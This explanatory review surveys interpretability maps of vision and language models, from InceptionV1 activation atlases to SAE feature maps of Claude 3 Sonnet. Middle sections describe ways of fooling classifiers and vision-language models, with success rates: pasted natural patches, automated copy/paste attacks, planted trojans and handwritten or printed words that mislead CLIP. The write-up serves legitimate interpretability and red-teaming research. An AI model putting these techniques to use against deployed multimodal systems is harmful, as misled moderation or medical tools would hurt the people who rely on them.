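### From textures to objects in InceptionV1

The atlases of InceptionV1 contain textures and simple patterns in the early layer mixed3b, parts that many classes share in mixed4c, and something close to the classes themselves in mixed5b, the last layer before the logits. Carter and colleagues illustrate this with the regions of each layer that support the class "cabbage", which become more specific and complex from one layer to the next. Part of the change may come from activation vectors in later layers covering a larger patch of the photograph.

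The sharing is easiest to see in the water region of mixed4c. Its pictures show lakes and oceans without animals, yet the labels include "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus" alongside "lakeside". The network evidently uses similar water activations as evidence for places and for the animals that live there. The map also has a large region for people, although very few ImageNet classes name a kind of person. The labels there are mostly things people use, wear or do, such as "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball". Skin colour varies little across these pictures. Carter and colleagues suspect this reflects the training photographs, but averaging within cells could also have removed some of the variation.

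Mixed4a has one vague area for mammals. By mixed4b, animals and people are in separate areas, with some fruit and other food between them. In mixed4c the areas break up into small "peninsulas", which become more specialized in mixed4d and mixed4e. The pictures support the general claim that the network separates kinds of animal gradually. The peninsulas are weaker evidence, because Carter and colleagues ran UMAP separately on each layer, and UMAP can turn a slight separation into a wide gap. Comparing distances within and between groups of animals in each representation space would show how much of the change is real. Rathore and colleagues' TopoAct clusters the original vectors to look for branches of this kind.

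Some concepts also seem to merge. In mixed4c, sand and water have separate cells, both with strong attribution to "sandbar", while in mixed5b a single picture combines them. The network may have learned to detect sand beside water. However, larger patches contain both more often, and averaging sand and water vectors in one cell would give a similar picture, just as fur and grass gave furry grass. Comparing the individual vectors with the cell's average would show whether averaging produced the combined picture.

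### Fireboats and streetcars

To see how the network recognizes a fireboat, Carter and colleagues highlighted the cells that support that class. In layer mixed4d, three groups stand out, which show windows, cranes and water. The window cells support "streetcar" even more strongly than they support "fireboat". The two classes differ mainly in their surroundings, with water around fireboats and buildings around streetcars.

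In an invented example, windows add 1.5 to the "fireboat" logit and 2 to the "streetcar" logit. Water adds 1 to "fireboat" and subtracts 1 from "streetcar", while a crane adds 1 to "fireboat" and doesn't change "streetcar". Windows alone favour "streetcar", but all three together favour "fireboat" by 3.5 to 1.

The comparison supports the claim that one kind of window activation counts towards both classes. Attribution is computed from the network's own gradients, so it is evidence about the network and not only about which objects appear together in photographs. It is still an estimate, because several nonlinear layers lie between mixed4d and the logits. Carter and colleagues say they cherry-picked the examples for brevity.

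The atlas can't establish that the contributions add together in the way the plus signs imply. A later layer might respond to a crane only when there is water nearby, and both would still receive positive attribution. An experimenter could test this by replacing the activation vectors for windows, crane and water in photographs of fireboats with vectors from neutral patches, in all eight combinations. If the effects are additive, replacing the crane and water vectors together should lower the fireboat logit by the sum of the drops from replacing each alone. Carter and colleagues pasted objects into photographs for other pairs of classes, which tests the whole network instead of one layer.

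### Paths across the map

Some paths across the mixed4c atlas also seem meaningful. Carter and colleagues traced one along which fruits change in size and number, another from a single person to a crowd, and a third from water to a beach to rocky cliffs. Along a fourth, plants become blurrier. Carter and colleagues suggest that the network could use blur to estimate an object's size, because the foliage behind insects in close-up photographs is blurrier than the foliage behind monkeys.

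Carter and colleagues warn that they drew these paths afterwards, on the plane, and don't know what the paths do in the representation space. A smooth curve on the plane may jump back and forth between distant vectors. Selection is also a problem, because anyone can draw many curves across an atlas and keep the few that make sense. The crowd path would be more convincing if someone counted the people in the photographs and found that the count changes steadily along some path in the original space.

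Gilboa and Gur-Ari had a case where they knew the quantity in advance. They shifted handwritten digits sideways by every possible amount, wrapping them around the edge of the image, and trained networks to name the digit. In the atlas of a network with 2,048 neurons in its second-to-last layer, each digit formed a ring, and position around the ring corresponded to the shift. A network with only 20 neurons there had no such rings, although it was almost as accurate. They found similar differences on two other datasets:

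| Dataset | Accuracy, narrow network | Accuracy, wide network | Visible only in the wide network's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.0% | 99.0% | 4s with a closed top, 2s with a loop, 7s with a crossbar |
| Shifted digits | 96.0% | 96.8% | Amount of shift |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 83% | 82% | Colour of cars, direction horses face |

None of this extra information helps with the original task. Gilboa and Gur-Ari guessed that it might help with a new task, and tested this on separate networks. They trained the networks to recognize how far a digit had been shifted, then froze every layer except the last and retrained the last layer to name the digit. All the networks were about equally good at recognizing the shift, but the wider ones were much better at naming the digit.

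Some of this is simply because the images have 784 pixels, and a layer with fewer neurons may have to discard information. Accuracy rose fastest up to a width of 784, where it only matched that of a linear classifier working on the raw pixels. The slower gains beyond that width are better evidence that the networks learned useful features. The narrow networks were also deeper, to keep the number of weights about equal, so depth may have contributed. In a second test, with convolutional networks trained to sort photographs into three broad categories, accuracy on finer categories again rose with width. The retraining tested the hypothesis drawn from the map without relying on the map's layout.

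### Maps of neurons that reveal unwanted features

Other researchers map the neurons themselves, partly to find ones that respond to something irrelevant to the task. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, compare neurons by how the whole layer responds to their synthetic images. They make several images that strongly activate neuron i, run them through the network, and record the average activation of every neuron in the layer as a vector rᵢ. The distance between two neurons is then

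d(i, j) = √((1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / 2)

This distance is 0 if the two sets of images affect the layer in the same way and about 0.71 if the vectors are perpendicular. The method needs no dataset, which is useful when a company has not released its training data. UMAP turns the distances into a map but tends to hide outliers inside clusters. Bykov and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for outliers in the distances themselves.

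In the image classifier ResNet18, the synthetic images for one of the outliers among the 512 neurons of a late layer resembled Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues tested this neuron on pairs of photographs that were identical except for a watermark of random Chinese characters on one of them. Its activation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.94, which means that a randomly chosen watermarked image had a 94% chance of activating it more than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The neuron's neighbours on the map also responded to the characters. In another classifier, DenseNet121, they found a neuron that detects Latin text with an AUC of 0.84. The AUC was still 0.81 after the whole network was trained further on chest X-rays.

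Being an outlier only suggests that something is wrong with a neuron. The Latin-text neuron appeared only after Bykov and colleagues widened the search from the top 1% of outliers to the top 3.5%. In the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, but the other five seemed to detect rare, natural things. In a controlled test, Bykov and colleagues trained a network on both photographs and handwritten digits to test whether outlier detection could pick out the ten digit outputs. The version of the distance used for the watermark searches had an average AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary correlation between activations, but the correlation needs a dataset. Outlier detection would also miss watermark detectors if a layer had so many that they were no longer unusual.

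Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, describe each neuron by the real image patches that activate it most. They run about 30 patches per neuron through a version of CLIP and average the resulting vectors. Because CLIP places text and images in the same space, a user can search for neurons by typing a word. In their UMAP layout of a late layer of ResNet50v2, neurons related to animals are on the left and those related to transport are in the centre. The layout includes over a hundred neurons related to dogs.

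The distances on this map come from CLIP, not from the network under study. Dreyer and colleagues point out that zebra stripes and the stripes of a fish may be close together on the map but play different roles in a model that has to tell the two animals apart. They therefore also estimate how much each neuron contributes to each class. For "ox", the important neurons included ones for palm trees, carts and Indian people, as well as horns and fur.

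Dreyer and colleagues then generated images containing these things but no ox. With only one of them present, the "ox" logit separated the generated images from real photographs of oxen with an AUC above 0.98. With all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the images. This is good evidence that the combination affects the network's answer, though the logit still distinguishes most of these images from real oxen. In each of 26 other classes, they found important neurons that did not match any feature they had listed as valid, such as neurons for snow in the class "shovel". They did not report the generated-image test for each of these classes, so these results rest on their lists and on CLIP's matching of neurons to features.

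### What excites and inhibits a single neuron

The atlas by Hamblin and colleagues maps how images raise or lower one feature. It is meant to explain inhibition, which ordinary pictures of a neuron barely show. Because of ReLU, a neuron gives the same output whether it receives +5 and −5, −5 alone, or nothing. The −5 matters only in the first case, where the neuron would otherwise have fired. Hamblin and colleagues call images that produce this first case "tense".

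One neuron in mixed3b, for instance, seems to be suppressed by smooth, low-frequency patterns, judging by the synthetic image that inhibits it most. The tense regions of the atlas show where these patterns occur together with whatever excites the neuron, and the inhibition keeps its response moderate. To show both influences in one image, Hamblin and colleagues take the absolute values of each cell's average attributions before optimizing the image. They then run the image back through the network and colour its border by the activation it produces.

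Superposition can create tense regions that are unrelated to the feature. Hamblin and colleagues trained toy networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers, which requires 12 hidden neurons for an exact solution. With fewer neurons, each number interfered with the outputs for the others, and negative weights cancelled the interference. The same may happen in InceptionV1. In its deeper layers, the images with strong attribution were largely the same for different neurons, even though the images that activated each neuron most were almost all different. This overlap was smaller in early layers, so the atlas is easier to trust there.

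### Features that depend on the rest of the image

An activation vector in a vision transformer can depend on the whole image, because attention moves information between patches, whereas in a convolutional network it depends only on the patch around its position. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found features that depend on more than the local patch in DINOv2, a transformer trained on unlabelled images. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features on the model's last layer, laid out the decoder directions with UMAP, and coloured each feature by its importance for classification, segmentation (outlining objects) and depth estimation.

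Classification uses features from all over the map, while segmentation and depth estimation draw on smaller regions. Fel and colleagues also compared features in the original space, where the 100 most important features for each task have more similar directions than 100 random features and occupy fewer dimensions. The top 50 features for segmentation all respond to the edges of objects and form a tight cluster. For depth, the researchers altered images in ways that suppressed shadows, kept the outlines of objects or emphasized perspective, and compared how the features' responses changed. The features fell into three groups, sensitive to perspective, shadows or changes in texture, although some were sensitive to more than one.

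The most surprising features are called "Elsewhere" features. One is active on nearly every patch of a photograph of a rabbit except those that show the rabbit, and it stops being active if the rabbit is masked out. Such features are among the three most important for several animal classes. A reader who saw only the patches that activate such a feature would see grass or sky and mistake it for a background detector. For transformers, exemplars should therefore include the whole photograph with the active patches marked, and removing the object is a better test than looking at more patches.

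The map is a poor guide to which features are active together. How often two features are active together correlates only weakly with the similarity of their directions (r = 0.28), and lines drawn between pairs that are often active together cross the whole map.

### Mapping the inside of a concept

An SAE feature is a single direction, so it can show how strongly a concept is present but not which variety of it. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace the single directions with small blocks of them, a method they call a block-sparse featurizer:

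x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

Each D is a block of b directions, and each z is a vector of b numbers. For any activation vector, only the k blocks with the longest z vectors stay active. The length of z gives the strength of the concept, and its direction gives a position within the concept, which the researchers plot with PCA.

They applied this to the curve detectors of InceptionV1. Individual neurons and SAE features each respond to a narrow range of orientations, but a single block stayed active for curves at every orientation. As the curve turned through 360 degrees, the largest component of the block's output, which accounted for 59% of the variance, went round a loop once. A second component, which accounted for 18%, went round twice, so it takes the same value for curves that point in opposite directions. This would explain why some of the network's neurons respond to curves in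 both directions. Because the researchers controlled the angle of the curves, the loop is better evidence than a path that someone notices on an atlas.

In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, one block covers both cabbages and cauliflowers. When the researchers made synthetic images for points sampled along paths through this block, the images changed smoothly from leaves to florets. Each point is a definite combination of the block's directions, unlike a point along a path on a UMAP layout. Another block responds to brightness. When the researchers rendered twelve 3D models under a moving sun, the block's strength followed the scene's measured brightness.

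Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, use a map of this kind to change a model's output. They lay a grid over a block for pretzels in SDXL, an image generator, and set the model's activations to one grid point after another. The generated pretzels are twisted, braided or knotted in different ways. This shows that position in the block affects the image the model generates, which an atlas can't show by itself. The published examples don't show how often the method works this cleanly.

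The article also concludes that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions. In DINOv3, blocks with room for 16 dimensions used about three on average. This suggests that concepts don't need all 16, but it is weaker evidence that they need more than one. Two of the three versions of the method limit only the number of active blocks, so a block can use a spare dimension to lower the reconstruction error without penalty, even for something only loosely related. The average also doesn't show how many blocks use just one dimension. Fel and colleagues got better evidence by counting the bits needed to record which blocks are active, their values and the remaining error. They found that blocks of two to four directions describe DINOv3's activations in fewer bits than single directions do.

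## Image patches that change a classifier's answer, found by reading an atlas

Carter and colleagues used their two-class atlases to predict mistakes that InceptionV1 would make, and then tried to cause those mistakes. Activations near one edge of these plots favour the class on that side. If a picture near that edge shows an object that belongs to neither class, pasting the object into a photograph should push the network's answer towards the favoured class.

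### Locomotives, baseballs and noodles

The plot comparing "snorkel" with "scuba diver" has clear tubes and birdlike shapes on the snorkel side. The scuba side has sharklike shapes and a round, shiny, metallic shape that also strongly supports "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues think the network uses its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. If so, pasting a locomotive into a photograph of a snorkeller should make "scuba diver" more likely. They pasted an object like the metallic shape into one such photograph, and the answer shifted as predicted.

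In the plot for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark side could show either the red stitching on a baseball or a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. A small baseball pasted onto a photograph of a grey whale changed the answer to "great white shark". A larger one changed it to "baseball". Some invented logits show why size matters. Suppose a small baseball adds 2 to "great white shark" and 6 to "baseball", and doubling its size doubles both amounts:

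| Patch | "grey whale" | "great white shark" | "baseball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Small baseball | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Baseball twice the size | 10 | 13 | 15 |

With these numbers, "great white shark" wins only if the baseball is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the size of the small one.

The third plot compares "frying pan" with "wok" and shows noodles on the wok side, strongly attributed to "carbonara". Noodles don't look like a wok, so resemblance probably isn't the explanation. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs show noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. In the photograph they tried, the noodles lowered the original class's score less than the other patches had. They point out that the noodles were closer to the centre of the plot, where the two attributions differ less. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, but it also implies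 that patches from nearer the edge should change the classifier's answer for more photographs.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, noodles in the corner of the image fool the network 45% of the time, while some patches that exploit a shared detector succeed up to 93% of the time.

### Testing each patch on 1,000 photographs

Results from single photographs are weak evidence, so Carter and colleagues tested a set of ten patches for each comparison, including the one already described. They pasted each patch into 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the class they wanted to replace. The classifier's answer changed to the intended class in about 2 of 5 photographs, and in about half when they used the best of the four corners and the most effective patch size.

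A patch can also change the answer by hiding part of the photograph. In the invented example, covering a part of the whale worth 2 points would lower "grey whale" to 8, and "great white shark" would win with 9 even if the patch were blank. This is more likely when the classes are similar, because the intended class is often already in second place. Carter and colleagues therefore compared each patch with one made of random noise, which also hides part of the photograph but looks nothing like a baseball. The results support the prediction only if the chosen patch changes the answer to the intended class more often than the noise patch does.

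However, noise is a fairly weak control. It has no outline or smooth shading, so the comparison doesn't show that the object has to be a baseball. A tomato or a clock might work too. Pasting in unrelated objects would test this. Objects from the whale side of the plot would be an even better test, because the map predicts that they make "grey whale" more likely.

Choosing the best position raises the success rate because a photograph counts if any of several attempts works. If each corner worked 40% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would work in 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87% of photographs. The actual rate rose only to about 50%, which suggests that the classifier's answer is easy to change for some photographs and hard for others, wherever the patch goes. Extra attempts also help noise, so for a fair comparison it should be given the same choice of corners and sizes. The lower figure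 is the better estimate for someone who pastes a patch once, while the higher one applies to an attacker who can try several versions and keep the best.

Carter and colleagues say that not all pairs of classes reveal such patches, that some pictures on the plots have no effect when pasted, and that they tested only one model. The rate of 2 in 5 therefore doesn't predict how often a promising picture on a new atlas will lead to a working patch. They also say that adversarial patches, which an optimizer designs to change the classifier's answer, work far more reliably, and that another approach would probably be better for a systematic search. But they found these weaknesses by reading the atlas, without knowing beforehand to look for them.

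### What the test establishes

Before the test, the picture of the baseball was weak evidence. An optimizer had produced it, possibly from an average of several activation vectors, and its position depended on an approximate attribution. Any of these steps could have suggested a confusion that the network doesn't have. The test avoids these problems because its result depends only on how the network classifies altered photographs.

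The test does not confirm the explanation, though. The network may have a detector that responds to both stitching and teeth, or it may react to a round white object in water for some other reason. One check would be to remove the suspected direction from the activation vectors at the baseball's position and see whether the answer returns to "grey whale".

The atlas also contributed more to finding some patches than others. Many people would guess that noodles go with woks, but few would think of putting a baseball on a whale. Researchers could test the atlas's contribution fairly by showing the plots to one group of people and only the class names to another, then comparing how well their suggested patches work.

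### Searching for patches automatically

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, started from optimized patches instead of a map. They adjusted the internal activations of an image generator until the patch it produced made the classifier ResNet50 give a chosen answer. These patches tend to contain recognizable shapes. The ones that changed the answer from "bee" to "fly" contained coloured balls, which suggested a traffic light. When the researchers pasted a real traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

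The traffic light tests the researchers' interpretation, because an optimized patch might work through a subtle pattern that nobody notices. For most pairs of classes, the researchers tried ten natural patches. They present the six of 50 photographs where the effect was largest, so the examples show that such mistakes exist but not how common they are.

Casper and colleagues also tried a method inspired by the atlas, in which they compared feature visualizations of the two classes. The pictures for "fly" contained little that resembled a traffic light. Those for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant", although blue objects did change the classifier's answer from Indian to African elephant. The optimized patches may do better because the optimizer works with photographs of the original class, so it can find features that matter only when a bee is present. The pictures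 showed whole output classes, not activations from real photographs, so this did not test the atlas itself.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search. Their method, SNAFUE, has four steps:

1. Optimize synthetic patches that turn one class into another, and keep the ten best.
2. Run these and 265,457 natural image patches through the network, and record their activation vectors in the second-to-last layer.
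3. Select the 300 natural patches most similar to a synthetic one by cosine similarity, leaving out any for which the intended class is among the network's top ten answers.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the original class, and keep the ten that most increase confidence in the intended class.

The search compares vectors in the representation space, so no two-dimensional layout can distort it. It found working patches for all nine earlier copy-and-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of, including three by Carter and colleagues.

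They then paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most confuses it with, which produced 50,000 natural patches. Of these, 6.9% worked at least half the time. In a control with the same amount of screening, pieces of photographs of the intended class did only somewhat better, at 10.4%. The final screening and the measurement seem to have used the same 50 photographs, so the rates may be lower on new ones.

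Results were much worse for unrelated classes. When the researchers tried to turn items of clothing into traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked at least half the time, although the synthetic patches usually did. All three cases from the atlas involve similar classes, where a small change can be enough to switch the answer. The automated results also need a human check, because some patches that turned "hippopotamus" into "Indian elephant" showed African elephants.

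In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how well pictures help people find faults that researchers have planted in a network. They trained 12 such faults, called trojans, into a ResNet50. One made the network label photographs containing a fork as "cicada", though it worked on only 31% of them. For each of nine methods, 100 people looked at the pictures it produced and tried to pick what triggered each fault from eight options. No method helped them choose correctly more than half the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. SNAFUE and the patches from image generators were among the best methods. Feature visualization that builds images from waves was among the worst, but a version that draws the image with a small neural network did well.

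The benchmark did not include atlases. An atlas made from ordinary photographs would probably not show a trigger such as a smiley-face sticker, because hardly any of them would contain one. Casper and colleagues also caution that trojans may be easier to find than natural faults, since networks learn trojans unusually strongly.

### Written words that mislead CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues found a different weakness in CLIP. Many of its neurons respond both to an object and to written words associated with it. One responds to piggy banks and to dollar signs, which suggests that writing dollar signs across a photograph should change CLIP's answer to "piggy bank".

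To test such predictions, Goh and colleagues printed a text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They counted a success if a simple classifier trained on CLIP's neurons gave the intended class as its top answer and had not done so before. The texts covered 7 to 8% of the pixels in these four cases:

| Text | Intended class | How the researchers found it | Success |
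|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | Looking at neurons | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | Trying class names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Looking at neurons | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Looking at neurons | 36.4% |

Carter made activation atlases of CLIP for this project, but the researchers found the attacks by examining individual neurons and by a brute-force search through short class names. Once they knew that CLIP could read, they could find effective texts without examining its neurons. Handwriting can also fool the model, so an attacker needs only pen and paper, as OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* points out.

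Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, came closer to the fair trial that the atlas patches lack. They described each neuron by a set of words whose CLIP vectors add up to roughly its effect on the output. To make a picture of a dog that CLIP would classify as a deer, they took the 100 neurons most relevant to telling the two apart and collected the words these neurons mix up with "deer". A language model wrote scenes containing a dog and some of those things, and an image generator drew them. The researchers removed any pictures that contained a deer or lacked a dog. They repeated the process with words from random neurons, and with words chosen only because their vectors were close to the difference between the two class names. The table gives the average number of successes per 100 pictures:

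| Picture shows | CLIP's answer | Relevant neurons | Class names only | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird | Frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship | Automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship | Truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse | Automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The success rates are low, but the relevant neurons did best in every case, so they provided information that the class names did not. The advantage for birds and frogs is small compared with the variation between runs.

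Attacks of this kind still work on newer models. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025), Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues showed that pasting a logo or other graphic into the corner of a picture can mislead models that combine vision and language, whether or not the graphic contains text. The attacks exploit graphics that are common in training images from the web, but cleaning up the training data made little difference.

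*Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) notes that people now use CLIP in healthcare and content moderation, where misleading text could cause harm. *Dyslexify*, a later version of the same work, traces the problem to attention heads in the second half of the network that pass information about written text to the output. Switching off these heads improved performance by up to 22% on images with misleading text, without retraining. This links the mistake to specific parts of the network, which can't be done by pasting a baseball onto an image of a whale.

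## Maps of sparse autoencoder features in language models

Researchers who map a large language model usually plot its SAE features rather than its activation vectors. They describe features with written labels, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code", instead of the pictures used in atlas cells, because optimizing pixels does not work on text.

### How a feature gets its position and its label

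Bricken and colleagues published the full recipe for the map they made in 2023. The map combines two of their dictionaries for a one-layer language model, one with 4,096 features and one with 512:

1. They represented each feature by its decoder direction, which has one number for each of the layer's 512 neurons.
2. They laid out all 4,608 directions together using UMAP, with cosine similarity, 15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.05.
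3. They ran UMAP again with ten dimensions instead of two, then grouped the features with HDBSCAN, a variant of the DBSCAN algorithm.
4. They had the language model Claude 2 write explanations of the features.

Clusters that overlap on the map may be separate in step 3, because ten dimensions have more room than two. But as with the single-cell maps, the clusters are not an independent check on the layout, because both come from UMAP.

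Bricken and colleagues had Claude 2 explain each feature after reading 49 passages. Ten came from the feature's strongest range of activation, two from each of 12 weaker ranges, and five were random. The last ten showed the tokens that most strongly activated the feature, but in other contexts, which helps to distinguish a feature for "the" from a feature for "the" in writing about machine learning. Claude 2 then predicted the feature's activations on 60 other passages from the explanation alone. In the same test on a model with random weights, features got a higher median score than those of the trained model. Many of them responded to a single token wherever it occurred, which is easy to describe and predict. An accurate label therefore doesn't prove that training taught the model the concept.

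Bricken and colleagues also suggest why related features have similar decoder directions. Several features might respond to full stops in different kinds of text but all lead the model to predict a space and a capital letter next. To have similar effects, they must add similar vectors to the layer's activations. If this is right, a map of decoder directions groups features by their effects as well as by what activates them.

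Bricken and colleagues found that when features had similar decoder directions, their encoder weights, which detect the features, pointed in less similar directions. This keeps one feature from responding to inputs that should activate another. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights. A map of the encoder weights could therefore look quite different from a map of the decoder weights.

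Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used decoder directions to compare two classifiers that detect suicidal ideation in Reddit posts. One was trained only on real posts, and the other was also trained on synthetic posts about neglected topics such as immigration. Ghanadian and colleagues coloured each feature by the topic whose posts activated it most on average. This can make features look more specialized than they are, since a feature with an average activation of 0.51 on posts about family and 0.50 on posts about money gets the family colour. They treat the map as exploratory. They also measured the cosine distance between the average representation of posts on a topic and that of unrelated posts, and concluded that the synthetic posts made the neglected topics more distinct. This measure doesn't depend on the map's layout.

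### Maps of written explanations

Marcílio-Jr and Eler mapped 36,864 features from a layer of SmolLM2, a small language model, using text descriptions of the features instead of their decoder directions. GPT5-mini wrote each description from the 16 passages that activated the feature most. A text-embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors, and hierarchical UMAP placed the vectors on the map.

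Maps based on decoder directions and maps based on embeddings of feature descriptions can group features differently. For example, one hypothetical feature might respond to "the" in physics texts, another to "the" in biology texts and a third to the names of particles. The first two may have similar decoder directions, because both make nouns more likely. A text-embedding model might instead pair the first with the third, because both descriptions relate to physics.

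Mistakes in the descriptions also affect the layout. The prompt for GPT5-mini marked the relevant token in each passage with double angle brackets, and some of the descriptions treat these brackets as part of the text. One describes words in software instructions as "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The map has a group of placeholder markers, and Marcílio-Jr and Eler give a pair of double angle brackets as an example. Some features may be in that group only because GPT5-mini described the markings in its prompt. Reading the passages without the brackets would show which ones.

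Many of the descriptions are also nearly the same. At least six amount to "arrows, bullets and similar symbols in menus and lists". The features may be versions of one concept, or they may differ in ways that 16 passages don't reveal.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues could put two dictionaries of features on one map because both describe the same 512 neurons. A broad feature from the small dictionary tends to appear near narrower features from the large one, a pattern the researchers call feature splitting. A second map adds a dictionary of 16,384 features.

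Their main example is base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary of 512 features has one base64 feature, the dictionary of 4,096 has three, and the dictionary of 16,384 has many more. Of the three, the first responds more to letters and the second more to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responds to base64 strings that decode into readable text.

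The split between letters and digits probably comes from how the model's text is cut into tokens. Two digits in a row would form a single token, so the token after a one-digit token won't start with a digit. The digit feature accordingly makes digits less likely to be predicted next.

Features can be close on the map even if one has not split into the others, so Bricken and colleagues also compared activations for a set of features about mathematics and physics. For each pair of features, they computed the cosine similarity between the two features' activations on the tokens where the first is active, then again on the tokens where the second is active. They linked the pair if the larger similarity was above about 0.4.

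Suppose a broad feature is active on 1,000 tokens and a narrow one on 50 of the same tokens, always with equal strength. Their cosine similarity over all 1,000 tokens is 50 / √(1,000 × 50) ≈ 0.22, which would be too low to reveal the connection, but it is 1 over only the 50 tokens where both are active. The links between features did not form a tree, because some features in the larger dictionaries combined parts of several broader ones.

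Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of very specific features, and that a small dictionary summarizes them. They also say that the "correct number of features" may not be well defined. Either way, the number of dots a topic gets on a map depends on the size of the dictionary. One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the".

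Splitting can also change the shape of the map. If a concept has split into 30 similar features, the 15 neighbours that UMAP uses for each feature may all come from that same concept, and the group can form an isolated cluster. In a smaller dictionary, the same concept might have three features and be connected to its surroundings.

### Neighbourhoods in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Their list of contributions credits a team member with making the UMAP layouts and clustering the "dictionary vectors", so the positions come from decoder directions. They do not give the UMAP settings.

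A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge lay near features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were further away, and features for tourist destinations elsewhere, including the Isle of Skye in Scotland, were further still. The neighbourhood seems to reflect both geography and tourism.

The neighbourhood of an immunology feature has several clusters. One is about people with weakened immune systems. In one direction from that cluster are features for particular diseases, then immune responses and the organs involved. In another are features for antibodies, then techniques such as vaccination. Legal and social immunity form a cluster well away from the medical ones.

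The neighbourhood around a feature for inner conflict has no clear clusters. Features about weighing trade-offs are near features about opposing principles and legal conflict, and some distance from features about emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt.

Templeton and colleagues conclude that distance between decoder directions corresponds roughly to how related the concepts are. They selected the neighbours by cosine similarity in the original space and used UMAP only to arrange them, so the presence of legal immunity features among the neighbours is stronger evidence than the wide gap around them on the map. The researchers also hand-picked the three examples and marked out the regions after seeing what the features were about, though the inner-conflict example is useful partly because it is less tidy.

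The three dictionaries also show splitting on a larger scale. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary becomes two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also add new features. A group of earthquake features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature comes only from the two larger dictionaries, and none of the nearest features in the smallest dictionary seems related to earthquakes.

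Nobody can read a map of the largest dictionary all at once, because about 12 million of its features are ever active, roughly six for every pixel of a high-definition screen. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (2025) cites overlapping dots and misleading neighbours as reasons not to lay out a whole dictionary. It starts from a chosen set of concepts and shows only the features associated with them. This makes the display readable but unexpected features harder to find, and finding them is one of the main reasons to draw a map.

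### Concepts that are missing from the map

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. To look for a concept, they gave the model a phrase naming it and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether the explanation specifically indicated the concept. The true coverage could be somewhat higher than 60%, because the method misses any feature that ranks below the top five or whose explanation is too vague.

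How often a concept appears in the training text largely determines whether it gets a feature. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. A dictionary became more likely than not to include a concept at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features, meaning features that are active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column of the table applies this rule:

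| Features in the dictionary | Share never active in the sample | Live features | Rarest concept with an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | About once in 1 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | About once in 3 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | About once in 12 million tokens |

By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. It is unclear whether a concept's frequency in the dictionaries' training text or in Sonnet's matters, because the two texts were very similar.

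A model can represent a concept that has no feature of its own on the map. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A map would show a dot for each but none for the combination. Maps also omit some of the model's activity, since the dictionaries' reconstructions explain at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% that corresponds to no feature.

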